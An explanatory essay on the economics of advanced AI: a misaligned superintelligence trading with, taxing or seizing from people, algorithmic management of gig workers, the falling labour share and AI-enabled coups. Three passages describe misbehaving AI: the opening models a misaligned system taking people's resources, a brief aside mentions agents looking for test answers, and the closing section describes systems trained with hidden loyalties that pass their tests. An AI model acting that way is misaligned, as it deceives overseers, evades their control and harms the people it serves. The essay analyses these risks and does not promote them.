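Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, considers a misaligned superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person. It is much stronger than any government and gives no weight to human welfare. Its goal is to make paperclips, and it needs zinc, which people own. Thompson argues that such a system would often have selfish reasons not to take everything.

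In the mildest case, people can still punish the system, for example by fining it or limiting its electricity. If the system believes the threat, it will buy zinc instead of stealing it. Suppose a theft does people 5 units of harm and punishing the system does them 3. They will punish it, so the system trades. If people depend on the system so heavily that punishing it would do them 8 units of harm, they will put up with the theft. Thompson says the same reasoning applies if the system wants human labour or political power instead of zinc.

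If nobody can punish the system, people may still be able to flee to a rival that takes less. A system that steals everything gets a lot once but loses part of its future supply when people leave, so a patient one takes only some of the zinc. This depends on having a better place to go. Acemoglu and Wolitzky include the same problem in their model, where a runaway may end up with another employer who uses force. If γ is the chance of that happening, *G* is the usual amount of coercion and *v* is what a free job is worth, then

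*u* = *v* − *G* × γ/(1 − γ)

Suppose a free job is worth 0.5 to a worker and the level of coercion is 0.5. Running away is then worth about 0.38 if one runaway in five ends up with another employer that uses force, and zero if half of them do. Competition between superintelligences would protect people very little if all of them used force.

Thompson next supposes that a single system rules everyone. It can seize all the zinc now, worth *S*, but people will then produce little and it will get only *s* in each later period. Or it can take a tax, worth *T* each period, that leaves people enough to keep working. The system's patience is δ, a number between 0 and 1 by which it multiplies the value of anything it gets one period later. Taxing is better when

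*T*/(1 − δ) ≥ *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*)

If *S* is 10, *T* is 4 and *s* is 1, the system will tax people when its patience, δ, is at least 6/9, or about 0.67. If δ is 0.9, taxing is worth 40 in total and seizing is worth 19. If δ is 0.5, taxing is worth 8 and seizing is worth 11. The system might also promise not to raise the tax, since people who trusted the promise would produce more.

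Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan, but its patience also depends on whether it expects to stay in power. If people or rivals had a 40% chance of overthrowing it in each period, a system with a patience of 0.99 should seize everything, because its effective patience would be about 0.59. An AI system that had just escaped its owner and might soon lose its computers would therefore be a worse ruler than one that nobody could remove.

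In the last case, the system has only one chance to take anything. People can respond by producing just enough for themselves, which leaves nothing worth stealing, so the system has to pay in advance if it wants more. Thompson takes this from a study of how people in west central Africa traded with bandits before colonial rule. If the zinc is worth 6 to the system on delivery and ignoring people is worth 3, the system will pay as long as it values a delayed delivery at least half as much as an immediate one.

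This argument has a large gap, because the system in Thompson's model can trade with people, steal from them or ignore them, but not force them to mine by threatening them. If people refuse to mine zinc, a thief can't take more than they have already mined, but a slave owner can make them mine more. Refusing therefore works only if people can also withstand the punishment for it, which is the problem Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *g* represents.

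### Would a rational slave owner be kind?

Thompson considers enslavement separately, defining it as owning what somebody produces without paying the market price for it. He argues that it changes little, because a patient superintelligence would look after its slaves as a sensible farmer looks after livestock. It would feed them, treat their illnesses and educate them if that raised their output over the long run, and it would have no reason for "gratuitous cruelty".

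In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, punishment gets the employer more effort for less pay, so it isn't gratuitous. A rational slave owner could keep workers healthy and still treat them badly. Education might not protect the slaves either, because the model implies that employers use more coercion on workers who are more productive in the job, so a worker is better off with a less productive employer. An employer who uses force also has more reason to teach skills that raise output in the job than skills that would help a worker leave. Workers have a reason to avoid learning the job skills, and even to sabotage the equipment.

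An AI system's self-interest would better protect people from being killed or starved, as long as their work was worth having. Thompson assumes it would be. He argues that a superintelligence would have better uses for its processing power, such as designing spacecraft, and would leave zinc mining to people because they have a comparative advantage in it. But the system would give up no more for their work than its replacement cost, which falls as computers and mining robots become cheaper.

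Suppose cheaper machines reduce the tax people can usefully pay from 4 to 1. What the system could get from them after seizing everything also falls, from 1 to 0.5, while the zinc they already hold is still worth 10. The patience the system needs to prefer taxing over seizing then rises from 0.67 to about 0.95, because people's future work is worth less compared with what they own now.

If the system could run the seized mines with robots, it would have even less reason to spare people. Say the robots produce 5 each period, after costs, while people would pay 4 in tax. Seizing the mines would then give the system more now and in every later period, so taxing would be the worse choice however patient the system was. The patience that can lead a ruler to spare its subjects could even harm them, because robots have to be paid for before they produce anything, and a patient system is more willing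 to wait for the return. If robots cost 30 now and added 3 in every later period, the system would buy them only if its patience were above about 0.91.

Thompson considers a superintelligence that needs nothing from people. He thinks it would have little reason to steal from them but might still harm them, for example through pollution, and suggests that they could pay it to stop. It is hard to see what they would pay with, since a system that needs nothing from them presumably doesn't need their money. They might offer not to interfere with it, but that offer is worth something only if they can interfere. Such a system might also want the land people live on, which would give it a reason to displace them.

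Human owners might keep forced workers even after machines became cheaper. Domar mentions that people may keep owning slaves for social prestige long after it stops being profitable. An owner with obedient robots might also enjoy having human servants.

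## How employers use software to direct work and set pay

Employers use software to direct millions of people at work and to calculate what some of them are paid for each task. Using software to assign, monitor, pay, discipline or dismiss workers is usually called algorithmic management. Andon Labs used language models as managers, but most employers use much simpler programs that can't hold a conversation.

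The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries which of 15 such tools their firms used. In results published in 2025, 90% of American managers said their firm used at least one, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain and 40% in Japan. The tools counted include programs that only draw up a rota, so the practice is often less harsh than these figures suggest. In the four European countries, about two thirds of managers reported tools that instruct or monitor workers, but only 35% reported tools that evaluate them.

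The survey asked managers, but not workers, about the software. Sixty percent of the managers thought it had improved their decisions, but nearly two thirds of those who used it had at least one concern, most often that nobody was clearly accountable when it got something wrong.

### How an app manages a driver

Ride-hailing and delivery apps do nearly everything a supervisor would do:

1. Recording. The app logs where drivers are, how fast they go and how hard they brake, and which offers they accept. Some platforms also track workers off duty, according to a Human Rights Watch investigation that Sathuluri describes in *Why Gig Platform Wage Theft is a Governance Crisis* (2026).
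2. Assignment. When a customer orders, the software picks a driver and sends an offer, which the driver has a few seconds to accept.
3. Pay. The software calculates a sum for that trip and shows it with the offer.
4. Rating. The customer scores the driver, and the score can affect which jobs the driver gets later.
5. Discipline. If the score falls too low or the driver's behaviour looks like fraud, the software can suspend the account.

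Kambria Dumesnil, a policy researcher, delivered meals for several months. In *The Case for Regulating App-Based Work* (2026), she writes that when she turned down a poor offer, she often waited 15 to 20 minutes for another. When a customer took back a tip, offers seemed to come more slowly, but she had no way to find out whether the two were connected. Drivers who suspect that an app punishes refusals may accept bad offers to be safe, even if it doesn't.

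Customers' prejudices can affect a company's decisions through ratings. *Understanding, Challenging, and Demystifying Perceptions of Gig Worker Vulnerabilities* (2025) cites research in which African-American workers got lower ratings, which affected their access to jobs and pay. This can happen even if nobody at the company is prejudiced and the software has no information about race.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for using software to suspend drivers in Europe between 2018 and 2022 without meaningful human involvement. CNA's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that some drivers lost access because the software flagged them for taking detours to raise the fare. The authority said software had also permanently removed some drivers with low ratings. Uber denies this and has appealed. It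 says it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021 and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. The authority accepts that Uber has since changed its practices, according to Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers*.

Uber drivers in Britain could once check their pay easily, because Uber charged passengers by time and distance and kept a fixed share, first 20% and later 25%. In 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing, which Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) examined with drivers' help in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*. Uber now calculates the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using the place, the time, the chance of a cancellation and other factors it doesn't disclose. When it made the change, it removed passengers' fares from drivers' weekly statements, and it forbids drivers to ask passengers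 what they paid. It has since begun to show drivers its average cut for the week, but not its cut from each trip.

### Offers fitted to each worker

A company can profit from hiding its pay rule. Suppose four passengers each pay £20 for similar trips, and four drivers are free. The least each driver would accept depends on what else they could do with the time and how badly they need the money.

| Driver | Lowest acceptable pay | Pay at one rate for all | Pay with individual offers |
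|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | £9 | £13 | £9 |
| **Ben** | £10 | £13 | £10 |
| **Carl** | £12 | £13 | £12 |
| **Dina** | £13 | £13 | £13 |
| **Total for drivers** | | £52 | £44 |
| **Left for the company** | | £28 | £36 |

If the company has to pay everyone the same, it pays £13, because carrying only three passengers at £12 would leave it with £24 instead of £28. With individual offers it keeps £8 more, and half of that comes from paying Ana less. She may be accepting so little because her rent is due. Even without information about her rent, the software can lower her offers by a pound at a time until she refuses one, and record the last one she took.

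This works only if Ana doesn't know what Dina gets, since otherwise she might hold out for the same. It also works badly if there are rival employers, because Ana won't drive for less than £12 if another app would pay her that. Savings or a better job offer would also make it easier for her to refuse low pay. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model of forced labour, the employer spends money to make refusing worse for the worker, but here the company only needs to find out how bad refusing already is.

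Individual offers can also create work. If passengers would pay only £15 for these trips, the most profitable single rate would be £10, so Carl and Dina would stay at home and two passengers would get no ride. With individual offers, all four would drive. Ana would earn £1 less, while Carl and Dina would get work, but they would be hardly better off than if they had refused.

### Whether Uber does this

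The legal scholar Veena Dubal argued in 2023 that ride-hailing companies use data about where drivers live, when they work and what they hope to earn to set each driver's pay. Uber disputes her findings, according to Popular Information's *How companies are using AI to pay workers as little as possible*. One driver told Dubal he suspected the app of holding back rides when he was one trip away from a $100 bonus.

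In September 2026 Worker Info Exchange, which helps drivers obtain their data, took the dispute to court in Amsterdam with a collective action covering about 241,000 Uber drivers in the EU and Britain. The Insider's *Водители Uber подали в суд первый в своем роде иск* reports that one of them, Kola Oba, was offered £23 for a trip while a colleague with him was offered £27 for the same trip. Oba thinks he was offered less because he had often accepted cheap trips. Uber attributes such gaps to location data, promotions and testing, among other things. According to Geekweek's *Polscy kierowcy nie wytrzymali. Tajny algorytm obniżał im pensje*, Uber says it doesn't use a driver's history to set pay, and that the system can raise pay for unattractive trips.

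Uber's chief executive has told investors that the company aims to offer "the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on drivers' behaviour. This could just mean choosing which trips to send to which drivers, which wouldn't contradict the denial, but it is close to what the drivers suspect.

The best available data don't settle whether pay is adjusted for individual workers. Binns and colleagues trained a model to predict pay from more than 60 features of each trip, such as distance and time of day, and it explained 89% of the variation in 2024. The other 11% could still include noticeable personal adjustments. If trip pay has a standard deviation of £10, the unexplained part has one of about £3.30 (10 × √0.11), not much less than the gap Oba noticed.

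In the Oxford data, the drivers whose hourly pay held up tended to accept slightly more offers than the others. This counts a little against Oba's explanation, because if the software paid compliant drivers less, the drivers who accepted the most offers might be expected to have fared worst. But accepting more offers also reduces waiting, which raises hourly pay in any case.

Drivers in the Amsterdam case also complain of low offers for the return journey after a long trip, when their alternative is to drive home empty. An app could exploit this using only the driver's location, without a personal profile.

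Other industries may be adopting similar methods. newmoney's *Surveillance wages* reports that Dubal and Wilneida Negrón examined 500 companies that make software for managing staff and flagged 20 as high-risk. This is a judgement about products, so we can't infer from it how many employers use them to set pay individually.

### What happened to drivers' pay

The Oxford study provides the most detailed evidence on earnings. Data protection law lets people demand the data a company holds on them, and 258 British drivers did so through Worker Info Exchange. Binns and colleagues used the resulting records of 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024 to compare pay in the years before and after dynamic pricing began. They adjusted for inflation but did not deduct fuel, insurance or repairs.

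| Average pay per hour | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All time logged in and available** | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| **Only time driving to or carrying a passenger** | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

The first row uses a British employment tribunal's definition of working time, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2021, and the second uses Uber's. Dividing one by the other shows that drivers were busy about 60% of the time before the change and 53% after it. Longer unpaid waits therefore account for roughly four fifths of the fall in hourly pay. Uber doesn't pay drivers to wait, so extra drivers cost it very little and help passengers get a car quickly. By adding drivers, Uber could lower their hourly earnings even if it offered all of them the same rate.

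Uber's cut also changed. The average across trips stayed at 25%, as Uber says, but the median rose from 25% to 29%, and on some trips Uber took more than half. It also took a bigger percentage of expensive fares, so its share of the total money was higher than the average across trips. For example, if Uber kept 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, the average of the two percentages would be 25%, but Uber would have kept £17 of the £50, or 34%.

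Among the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that the study can't show that dynamic pricing was the cause, because passenger demand and the number of drivers changed at the same time. The country has about 100,000 Uber drivers, and those in the study were volunteers who had gone to a campaigning group for help. According to the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*, Uber said it did not recognise the figures and called some of the claims "totally false".

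For the Amsterdam case, Worker Info Exchange commissioned the consultancy Oxera to estimate drivers' losses. Richardson (2026), in *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay as UK drivers claim £5,300*, reports an average loss of £5,300 a year for affected British drivers since 2021. That average covers only the drivers who lost income, about two thirds of British drivers according to Libertatea's *Șoferii de Uber din România și alte 5 țări europene*. If the other third had each gained the same amount, the average loss across all British drivers would be about £1,800 a year.

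### What drivers gain

Uber's main defence is that drivers are free to refuse trips. According to Diario Libre's *Los conductores de Uber de Europa llevan ante la justicia el sistema* (2026), Uber says drivers see the exact destination and the pay before they decide. This freedom distinguishes the work from an ordinary job and rules out compelled labour in the strict sense. But a driver who needs £100 by tonight can refuse one offer much more easily than all of them.

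There is decent evidence that the apps benefit people in other ways. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (Li, Liu and Sundararajan, 2026) cites studies in which prices that rise and fall with demand shorten passengers' waits and keep cars busier, and drivers benefit from choosing their own hours.

In February 2024 the ride-hailing company Lyft promised drivers in large American markets at least 70% of what passengers paid each week, after external fees, and began showing them how it divided each fare. Smaller markets got the same terms three months later. Li and colleagues used data on 47 million rides in and around Los Angeles to compare drivers who got the new terms early with drivers who didn't. Depending on the method of analysis, drivers with the new terms worked between 8.6% and 33.3% more hours for Lyft. They also earned more per hour and per trip, and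 the better supply of cars attracted more passengers.

Preliminary results suggest that drivers who also worked for rival apps responded more strongly, so some of the extra hours may have come from Lyft's competitors. Competition between companies for workers is supposed to protect workers in this way. Lyft provided the data but didn't pay for the study. Li and colleagues conclude that such guarantees could replace minimum pay laws. That seems too optimistic, because a company can withdraw a guarantee it offers voluntarily.

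### Warehouses and data work

In warehouses, software sets the pace of work more often than it sets pay. A handheld scanner records each item a worker picks, so the employer can see how fast the worker is and how long every pause lasts. A US Senate committee chaired by Bernie Sanders reported in December 2024 that Amazon's warehouses had recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. It also described an internal Amazon study that linked faster work to more injuries. Amazon said the report was wrong, and that a second internal team had found the study's conclusions invalid. The comparison with the industry average can't show how much of the gap in injuries comes from monitoring, because Amazon's warehouses also differ from others in their machinery and promised delivery times.

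The EU agency Eurofound has linked software that monitors performance to exhaustion and to conflict between work and family life, according to Social Europe's *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*. How an employer introduces the software seems to matter. In an OECD experiment at three German firms, consulting workers improved the quality of their jobs and kept the productivity gains.

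AI systems depend on people who label pictures, rate answers and pick out violent or sexual text so that models can learn to avoid it. Time reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers who labelled such text for OpenAI took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI had agreed to pay their employer, Sama, $12.50 an hour. AI companies have since also hired doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and check harder examples at many times the Kenyan workers' rates. But people who do simple labelling are in a weak position to bargain, because a company can send the work to anyone anywhere with an internet connection.

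### What the law requires

The main new law is the EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024. It covers companies that organise paid work through a website or app at a customer's request and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive* notes that the company can be based anywhere and the work can be online, as long as people do it in the EU. A platform would have to follow the rules for a data labeller in Lisbon but not for one in Nairobi.

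The directive has several main requirements:

- If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee, and the platform has to prove otherwise. For contracts already running on 2 December 2026, the presumption applies only from that date, according to The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026).
- Platforms must explain how their automated systems monitor and evaluate workers.
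- They can't leave dismissals to software, and workers can ask a person to review other important decisions.
- They can't process data about workers' emotional state, monitor their private conversations, track them off duty or predict whether they will join a union.
- They must consult workers' representatives before bringing in such systems or substantially changing them.

None of these provisions sets a rate of pay or bars a platform from offering two drivers different pay for the same trip. They could still help drivers like Ana, because employees are generally entitled to a minimum wage where one exists, and a platform that has to explain its system may find it harder to hide what it is doing.

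Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia put the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026). Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employee status. According to 444.hu's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had introduced parts of the directive. Human Rights Watch (2026) found that eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft as of late November.

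The European Commission estimates that 43 million people in the EU work through platforms. A directive obliges governments to change their laws, so a courier in a country that missed the deadline generally can't yet use it against a platform. The Commission can take late governments to court, but that is slow. Some countries may also use the change to weaken existing rules. Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute told EUobserver that this was a serious risk in Czechia (report translated by Europinione). Poland's draft goes further than the directive requires and would let labour inspectors start the process of reclassifying workers, according to The Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026).

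Conditions for couriers can be very poor. Human Rights Watch cites a March 2026 survey of more than 1,000 food couriers in Paris and Bordeaux. They worked 63 hours a week on average and earned less than €4 an hour after expenses.

These rules do less for people in ordinary jobs. The EU's general data protection law, the basis of the Uber fine, restricts how any employer can use software alone to make serious decisions. But Social Europe points out that a system can comply with that law and still set unreasonable targets. The Commission has planned a Quality Jobs Act with a chapter on algorithmic management, and hoped to adopt its proposal in early December.

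California's No Robo Bosses Act, signed on 30 September 2026, takes almost the opposite approach to the EU by covering most employers but leaving out gig workers. From July 2027 an employer that relies mainly on software to discipline or dismiss somebody must have a person check the decision. The National Law Review's *California Now Requires Human Review of AI Firing Decisions* describes enforcement as weak, since employees can't sue for lost wages under the act and the civil penalty is $500 per violation.

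### Whose goal the software pursues

Software can direct work and set pay without having goals of its own. A company can set its software the goal of filling every trip as cheaply as possible, and the software may learn to offer less to drivers in debt because they accept it, even if nobody at the company thought of debt and the software has no data on it. The company wouldn't have planned this method, just as OpenAI didn't plan for its agents to look for test answers. But the company that owns the software would get the money, and it could see the results and change the goal.

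Lyft's owners controlled the software that set drivers' pay. When Lyft wanted its drivers to get at least 70% of fares, it changed the rule, and the software applied the new terms.

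## What happens when a few owners no longer need workers

Lyft had a reason to promise its drivers 70% of fares, because it can't carry passengers without them. A company whose cars drove themselves would have no reason to promise drivers anything, or to force anyone to drive. Forced labour needs guards and is a crime almost everywhere, while dismissing people, or never hiring them, is usually legal and cheap. If machines become good enough, the greater danger from owners may therefore be exclusion, in which people lose their income and political influence because nobody with money or power needs anything from them. This could happen without any owner intending it, just because each of them buys the cheapest labour.

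### How the labour share could fall

The labour share is the part of national income paid to people for work, and the rest goes to the owners of capital. How this share changes as machines multiply depends on how easily firms can use them in place of people, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. For example, if wages rise by 10% compared with the cost of machines, and firms respond by using 20% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2 (Albrecht, 2026, *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*).

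A standard formula for an economy's output is

output = (0.4 × K^ρ + 0.6 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is capital and L is labour, both measured so that they start at 1, and σ is the elasticity. The weights 0.4 and 0.6 are illustrative. If workers and machines each earn what they add to output, and the number of workers stays the same, then

labour share = 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × K^ρ)

| Elasticity of substitution | Labour share now | With 10 times the capital | With 100 times the capital |
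|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 60% | 94% | 99% |
| **1** | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| **2** | 60% | 32% | 13% |
| **Unlimited (perfect substitutes)** | 60% | 13% | 1.5% |

When the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is below 1, adding machines raises labour's share of income because workers become relatively scarcer and more valuable, but when it is above 1, labour's share falls. Most estimates for the past are well below 1.

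Suppose two households each have an income of $60,000 a year. The Novaks live on wages, and the Lindens live on income from capital and keep their share of all capital as it grows. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 2 and total capital grows tenfold, the Novaks earn about $112,000 and the Lindens get about $354,000. If capital grows a hundredfold, the Novaks earn $276,000 and the Lindens get $2.76 million. With the same hundredfold growth, if machines were perfect substitutes for people, the Novaks would still earn $60,000 and the Lindens would get $6 million.

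The Novaks never get poorer in this example, even when the labour share falls almost to zero. But the formula leaves out land, which machines could make more expensive, and differences between workers. When Korinek and Suh let workers differ in skill, a shrinking group of superstars earns more and more while most people's work loses much of its value. The Novaks' $276,000 could therefore be the average of a few very high salaries and many very low ones.

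### Trammell and Patel on inherited wealth

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless wars, taxes or spendthrift heirs interrupt it. In their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) say they think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. In the past, rich people who bought more machines also raised wages, because somebody had to work the machines, and extra machines were worth less without extra workers to use them. Once robots can do that work, the owners can keep adding robots without driving down their own returns, and nearly all income eventually goes to the owners.

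How unequal that would be depends on who owns the capital, and Trammell and Patel give figures for the stock that American households held in publicly traded companies in 2023:

| Households by wealth | Share of public stock |
|---|---|
| **Richest 1%** | 54% |
| **Next 9%** | 39% |
| **Next 40%** | 6% |
| **Poorest 50%** | 1% |

If a company paid $1,000 in dividends to 100 households in these proportions, the richest would get $540 and the poorest 50 would get an average of 20 cents each. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Housing makes up about half of the wealth held by the poorer half. Trammell and Patel expect an ordinary house to gain little value from automation, since houses don't help produce computers, robots or energy.

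Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everybody has the same and 1 if one person has everything. For American incomes before taxes and benefits it is 0.42, and for wealth 0.75. The highest ever recorded for a country's incomes is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel think full automation could push the coefficient to around 0.95, and then higher still, because rich people save more of their income and get better returns, partly by investing in private companies that small savers can't. Private companies held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today.

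Today a poor family can also catch up by working, and a poor country can catch up by combining its cheap labour with imported machines. If labour were worth little, neither could catch up this way, and a family that spent its fortune would have almost no way to earn it back.

### Taxes, competition and falling prices

Trammell and Patel propose a steep tax on large fortunes, but they admit that it would be hard to collect. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries. One raises its tax, so the investor puts all new money into the other. If capital earns 5% a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about a decade. At 100% a year, this would take a year at most. Robot factories also wouldn't need to be near skilled workers, so they could go almost anywhere. A tax haven that attracted enough of them might outgrow the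 countries trying to punish it.

Albrecht doubts both the forecast and the remedy. He accepts that capital's share of income may rise, but thinks the conditions for it to reach 100% are demanding. AI hardware may lose 30% of its value each year because better models come out. If savers also want 3% for waiting, the next machine must earn 33% a year to be worth buying, however many machines already exist. If returns fall below that, people stop adding capital and its share levels off, perhaps at 70% or 80%. Obsolescence limits capital's growth less than this suggests, though, because an outdated machine can keep working and the same money now buys a better one. And a labour share of 20% or 30% would be far below anything on record in rich countries.

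His objection to the tax is stronger. Suppose savers insist on a 5% return after tax. If the government takes half the return, machines have to earn 10% before tax, so firms install fewer of them. Workers then have less equipment, produce less and earn less, so they end up paying the tax through lower wages. This result applies to an economy that has settled down. In the one Trammell and Patel imagine, returns always exceed what savers insist on, so a moderate tax would slow growth without stopping it, and people who earn almost nothing from work have few wages to lose. The tax is therefore most harmful to workers during the transition, when many of them still depend on wages.

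Other taxes avoid some of these problems. Trammell and Patel later added that a flat tax on spending, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, wouldn't discourage saving. It would give people an income, but ownership would keep getting more concentrated. Taxing land and minerals wouldn't drive anything abroad, but natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income.

Another reply is that ownership matters less when goods are nearly free. Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* questions whether it matters who owns the robots if the robots meet everyone's material needs. In 1810, 81% of Americans with jobs worked on farms. Now about 1% do, yet food is cheaper and people found better-paid work that nobody in 1810 could have imagined. The essay suggests that Trammell and Patel are mainly worried about envy.

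Cheap goods would help, and they could let a small public payment buy a lot. But someone with no income can't buy even cheap food unless somebody provides the money, and cheaper robots don't make good city land cheaper. Farm workers who lost their jobs to machines could move to factories that needed them. Trammell and Patel dispute that there will be anything like those factories for workers who lose their jobs to AI.

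Competition between AI companies would probably keep their profits down. Trammell and Patel note that most of the gains from railways went to the people who used them to trade goods, and comparatively little went to the railways' owners. Returns on compute may also fall. In one of Korinek and Suh's extensions, compute earns very high returns while it is scarce and later earns about as much as any other capital. This would stop one AI company from collecting most of the world's income. But it wouldn't help the Novaks much, because the customers gaining most from cheap AI would be other firms, and the Novaks own little of those either.

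### What the figures show so far

Workers in American businesses other than farms received 53.0% of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest labour share since the series began in 1947, according to preliminary figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). For the whole economy, Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* cites a Wall Street Journal calculation that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of all income in the same quarter.

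It is much less clear that AI is responsible. According to Texas Border Business' *Nonfarm Business Sector Records Lowest Labor Share in Economic History*, the labor share was over 64% in 2001 and dropped substantially after the recessions of 2001 and 2007–2009, long before ChatGPT. It has fallen steeply again since early 2025. The New York Fed (2026) found that the decline since the pandemic followed a pattern similar to that of earlier periods.

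The size of the decline in labour's share also depends on what counts as income. Nearly 17 cents of every dollar of income goes to replacing worn-out or outdated equipment, and about 10 cents goes to taxes such as tariffs and sales tax. Neither amount goes to owners, but both make labour's share look smaller. Computers and software need replacing quickly, so the AI boom adds to replacement costs. After excluding both amounts, the Tax Foundation finds labour's share within its historical range, and the economist Joel Prakken finds no decline since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. However, Texas Border Business reports that the share of this net income going to profits, interest and rent has risen from about 17% in 2000 to 22.6%.

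The economy still seems to need workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that hours worked rose by 0.2% over the year and hourly pay rose by 1.0% after inflation. Output per hour rose by 2.1%, close to its average since 1947.

Labour's share of income is declining more slowly worldwide. The International Labour Organization put it at 52.3% in 2024, according to Gulf News' *Workers see dramatic fall in share of global income*. UN News' *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers’ share of wealth* (2024) reports that output per hour had grown by 58% since 2004 and labour income by 53%. These figures imply a share of about 54% in 2004.

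Ownership of the leading AI companies is concentrated, but not in one person's hands. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the company, OpenAI's non-profit foundation about 26%, and employees and other investors the rest. Voting power can be more concentrated than share ownership. In 2025, Google's two founders had just over half of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg had about 61% at Meta, although they owned far less of the stock. Meta's other shareholders, such as pension funds, share in the profits but can't outvote him.

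Ownership of AI computing power has shifted from universities and governments to companies. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 large systems. Companies owned 40% of the computing power in these systems in 2019 and 80% in 2025. About 75% of it was in the United States and 15% in China. Their data covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's total, so the percentages are rough.

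### Why rulers have needed ordinary people

People would lose bargaining power as well as money. Governments have long needed ordinary people to produce things, pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices, so people could bargain by refusing. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that this dependence is why modern states build schools, roads and fair courts. An engineer pays more tax than an illiterate labourer, so educating people pays for itself. If AI did the work, the government would get its money from the companies that own the AI and have less reason to spend it on anyone else.

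This can happen even if some jobs remain. Parents may always prefer a human teacher, but as Drago and Laine point out, somebody has to pay for the school. A government that no longer needs educated workers has lost one of its main reasons to fund it.

The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth, more poverty and worse government. Their rulers can get money from these resources without making the population productive. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, mining supplies about a third of state revenue, and an estimated 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

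But countries with similar wealth can share it very differently. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both got slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and in both, the same autocrat had ruled since the 1970s. Oman expanded its public services quickly, and child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's circle kept the money, and infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share wealth when they face a credible threat of revolt.

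Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect people from a ruler with advanced AI, because the ruler could spot a revolt early and put it down with drones. They also expect the curse to be stronger with AI than with oil, because oil eventually runs out and still takes people to extract.

Norway is Drago and Laine's main counterexample. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, and Norwegians are among the best-off people in the world. *Oil Wealth Dissatisfaction and Political Trust in Norway* (Listhaug, 2005) describes how the state took a large part in oil production and taxed it heavily. Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil. One study that Drago and Laine cite found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not. *Why do some resource-abundant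 countries succeed while others do not?* (Torvik, 2009) contrasts Norway and Botswana, which succeeded, with Nigeria and Venezuela, which did not.

This is somewhat encouraging for rich democracies. Norway shows that a democracy can manage a windfall, but oil provides about 30% of its state revenue, so it still needs its people to work and pay taxes. We can't infer from its experience what happens when voters have nothing to bargain with except their votes. Oil fields are also far easier to tax than data centres because they can't be moved.

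Votes may give people more power than the theory allows. Pensioners produce little and pay less tax than workers, yet democracies spend heavily on them because they vote and their children care about them. Trammell and Patel likewise think democracy could survive when labour is worth little. They suggest that people might keep some power because they can cause destruction. Relying on that is rather alarming, since it would also give governments a reason to watch everybody closely.

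### Seizing power without an army of people

Votes count only if the people with the guns respect the result. Coups often fail because soldiers won't shoot or officials ignore their orders, and AI could remove both obstacles. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who also wrote about AI-directed factories, examined this danger with Lukas Finnveden in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They describe three ways in which advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, take over an established democracy:

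- **Loyal workforces.** A head of state replaces soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only the head of state. There is then nobody whose refusal would matter.
- **Hidden loyalties.** Somebody at an AI company trains a system to serve them in secret. It passes its tests, other institutions come to rely on it, and it may build the same loyalty into the systems it helps to develop.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people get to use much more capable systems than anyone else has, for planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons, and use them to get far ahead of everyone who might resist.

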